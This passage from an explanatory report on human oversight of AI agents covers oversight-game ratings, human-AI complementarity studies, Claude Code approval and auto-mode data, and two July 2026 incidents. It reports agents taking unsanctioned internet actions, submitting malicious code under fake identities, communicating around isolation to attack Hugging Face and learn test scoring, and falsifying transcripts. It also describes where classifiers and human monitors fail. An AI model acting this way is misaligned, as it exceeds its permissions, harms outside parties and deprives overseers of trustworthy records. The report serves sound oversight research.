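If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins about 9% of games. Each model had a separate rating for each of its two roles in each game, and a general rating from a public leaderboard. The researchers compared these ratings to estimate how much a model's skill in each role grows with its general ability.

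They then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step must succeed, so the chances multiply, as they do for the five conditions of a working veto. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the calculated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These rates fall further as the gap grows.

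Debate did best because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mainly because more capable models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

No people took part, so these percentages don't measure how well human supervisors would perform. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors were often obvious to humans, that role-playing an escape differs from escaping, and that advanced debaters might collude against the judge. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The large differences between the games are more useful because they suggest that the way a task is set up can favour the overseer.

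*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from advanced science to detecting deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, against 49.9% for a majority vote of human participants. For the questions on which the model was least sure, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Human accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly on questions that the model got wrong.

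*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used tasks closer to real oversight, including spotting unsafe plans made by agents. The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and combined them into votes of three. Without help, the human votes were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The human votes and the model made some different mistakes, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78% accuracy.

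Some participants had help from an AI model. In one setup, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Human accuracy | No help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the helping model got wrong | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | 20.6% | 21.8% |
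| Detailed unsafe agent plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. The share of detailed unsafe plans that people missed rose from about 10% without help to 19% with suggested answers and 15% with smaller questions. When the model's first choice was wrong and a correct alternative was on the screen, people seldom chose the alternative, doing so 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying by AI systems. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The participants were paid online workers, not experienced supervisors.

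This result is discouraging for scalable oversight because people caught fewer of the model's errors when they had help. Shi and colleagues also tried rules for deciding, item by item, whether to trust the person or the model. Even the best rules did slightly worse on average than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate. A company can avoid choosing between them by letting either the person or the model veto an action, but this causes more false alarms.

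### People who see only flagged actions

People without help spotted 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in Shi and colleagues' experiment, while Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The tasks differ, and a vote of three people hides individual lapses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the testers missed commands more from inattention than from inability. This supports having people review only what a filter flags, though none of these experiments tested that.

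The result would depend heavily on how people treated a flagged action. Suppose Anthropic's classifier had sent the 937 commands it blocked to the testers for a final decision. If they had behaved as they did in the trial, they would have approved 800 of them, and the overall catch rate would have dropped from 89% to 13%. If the warning had made them reject 90%, the rate would have been about 80%, still lower than with automatic blocking. Letting a person overrule the filter can only reduce the catch rate on flagged actions. It does let the person release harmless actions that the filter blocked by mistake, but Anthropic's figures do not show how many there would be.

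The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people can stop an agent in time. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study could watch and interrupt agents as they worked, but the researchers counted wrong results, not harmful actions stopped before they did damage. None of the researchers followed supervisors for weeks, long enough to see whether they would start approving flagged actions as routinely as Anthropic's testers approved ordinary prompts.

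## Records from deployed agents and real incidents

Usage logs show how people supervise agents over months of ordinary work, which the experiments did not cover. The most complete logs come from Claude Code, where permission prompts were the default until August 2026. These logs record what users clicked, but seldom whether a click prevented harm. Incidents in which agents attacked real people or companies provide better evidence about preventing harm, because investigators can trace who noticed the attack and what stopped the agents.

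### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company suggests that many users click by reflex, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But the approval rate could also have risen because the agent improved or because users gave it more routine work.

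An approval rate is not a catch rate. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect supervisor rejects that one and approves the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approves everything unread scores 100%. In general,

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*]

where *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *c* is the catch rate, and *r* is the share of harmless prompts that the user rejects anyway, perhaps because the agent is about to edit the wrong file. If *p* is 0.001, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. An approval rate of 97% is then compatible with any catch rate at all. The evidence that people catch little comes from Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, not from these logs.

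Users do read some requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for tasks, 13 times the rate for single prompts. Plans come up less often than prompts, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted. This favours asking fewer, larger questions, much like Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that agents present related changes together.

The rejections don't show that reviewing plans prevents more harm, because most of the rejected plans were probably unwelcome rather than dangerous. A plan to "remove old files" also doesn't specify which files the agent will delete, so a user who approves a sensible plan and stops reading will miss a command that departs from it.

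Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% exempted programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% figure therefore covers only actions that still triggered a prompt, and users had no chance to refuse the others.

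### From approving to interrupting

Users who turn off approval prompts may still be monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening, which is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

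Part of the rise in interruptions is expected, because someone who approves every action can object at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the agent from early on.

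Users' reasons for interrupting are better evidence of whether the monitoring caught harm. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had already received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing damage was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The study shows that many users were paying attention, but not how many harmful actions went ahead because nobody interrupted.

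Monitoring also gets harder as agents work for longer, because few people will watch a screen closely for hours. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August, Anthropic was recommending its newer models for tasks that run for hours.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. These pauses help because they don't depend on the user noticing a problem, but an agent that has misjudged a risk has no reason to pause. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

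Anthropic also studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so people were less involved where the work was harder to check. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications from limited context, and it tended to overstate human involvement. But if 0.8% is roughly right, a company could require approval for irreversible actions alone. The supervisor of an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would then get about eight requests, few enough to read properly. The company would still need software that could recognise irreversible actions before the agent took them.

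### An automated reviewer replaces most prompts

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those within its project without review, while a classifier checks riskier actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification couldn't sway the decision. This gives the classifier some of the independence that the Patriot crew lacked.

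When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or shuts down if no user is present. The user is therefore called in when the agent has repeatedly tried something that looked dangerous. This is a better use of their attention than a stream of routine requests, but they face the same kind of prompt that users approved 97% of the time. For the most serious data leaks, Anthropic has removed the option to approve the action in auto mode, so a user who wants it must switch modes or run the command personally.

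Anthropic's trial did not show how many harmless commands the classifier blocks, but an earlier test gives some idea. In March, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of them. At least that version, then, did not achieve its catch rate by blocking nearly everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

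In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so a user who reads the request carefully has an advantage that a better classifier would not fully remove.

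Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

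The gap is in the same direction as the trial's result, but these users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional, and those who chose it may have been more careful or had less dangerous work to do. Flagging could also create a gap even if both modes did the same amount of harm. Suppose serious harm occurs in ten sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious too, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or how many were flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

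The comparison could also understate the benefit of auto mode, because its sessions tend to run longer and give an agent more chances to do damage. A fairer test would randomly assign accounts to each mode and count the harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

### Six agent hours for each employee hour

An automated reviewer reduces the human attention each action needs, but companies can then run more agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. These agents write far more than an ordinary team of six people would, and reading all their output would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

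*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department, based on an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

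An engineer could not keep up even by reading for all 168 hours of the week. Reading for four hours a week would cover about 1% of the output. Supervisors don't need to read everything, just as managers don't read every email their staff send, but someone or something has to choose the 1%. As in the earlier coverage calculation, the result depends mostly on how good that choice is.

Employees have begun using agents to sort requests from other agents. Hochstein describes one such agent and quotes an engineer who complained that agents raise trivial matters as urgently as serious ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Agents still spent 80% of session time waiting for a person's input, which gives companies a reason to let them wait less.

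Anthropic makes these agents and presses its staff to use them, so few other companies are likely to have gone as far. But its hiring is already relevant to Mitchell and colleagues' worry about beginners. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers, whose judgement Anthropic still relies on.

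### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents undergoing cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations in two incidents. The testers had disabled filters that normally block dangerous behaviour to measure what the models could do. The incidents therefore show how human oversight performs when other safeguards are missing, but not how often commercial products cause harm.

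The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They intervened quickly once they knew about the problem, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

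In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the code. This was human-in-the-loop oversight by someone who was not supervising the agent. Unlike a typical Claude Code user, the maintainer was judging a stranger's work and didn't need the agent to finish a task. One refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such code, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

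The other incident involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

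OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had several chances to intervene:

- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were passing messages through an internal service. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the service unavailable, staff discovered that agents had gained control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' access.
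- On 7 July, after some fixes, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. New agents found another way to communicate the next day.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- On 19 July, another alert drew attention to agents on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff connected them with the Hugging Face break-in and blocked the test from running.

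On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff had noticed the activity and could have stopped it. They let it continue because they did not understand how serious it was, not because of its speed or volume. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages. Stopping the June run might not have been enough, since agents in later runs got around the fixes that followed the July shutdown, but it would have given staff a reason to investigate before starting more runs.

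OpenAI did not veto the test until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. By then, Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, had detected and stopped the activity on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. Many of the attacking agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The veto did help contain the agents then active inside OpenAI.

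In both cases, staff could have ended the runs at any time, but nobody was following the agents closely enough to know that they should, so the oversight was closer to human-out-of-the-loop than to human-on-the-loop. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block actions as well as flag them. OpenAI later tested its automated reviewer on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Flags alone might not have stopped those actions, since staff had let the June run continue after an alert.

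Even afterwards, people could not review the agents' work unaided. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. METR says they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them.
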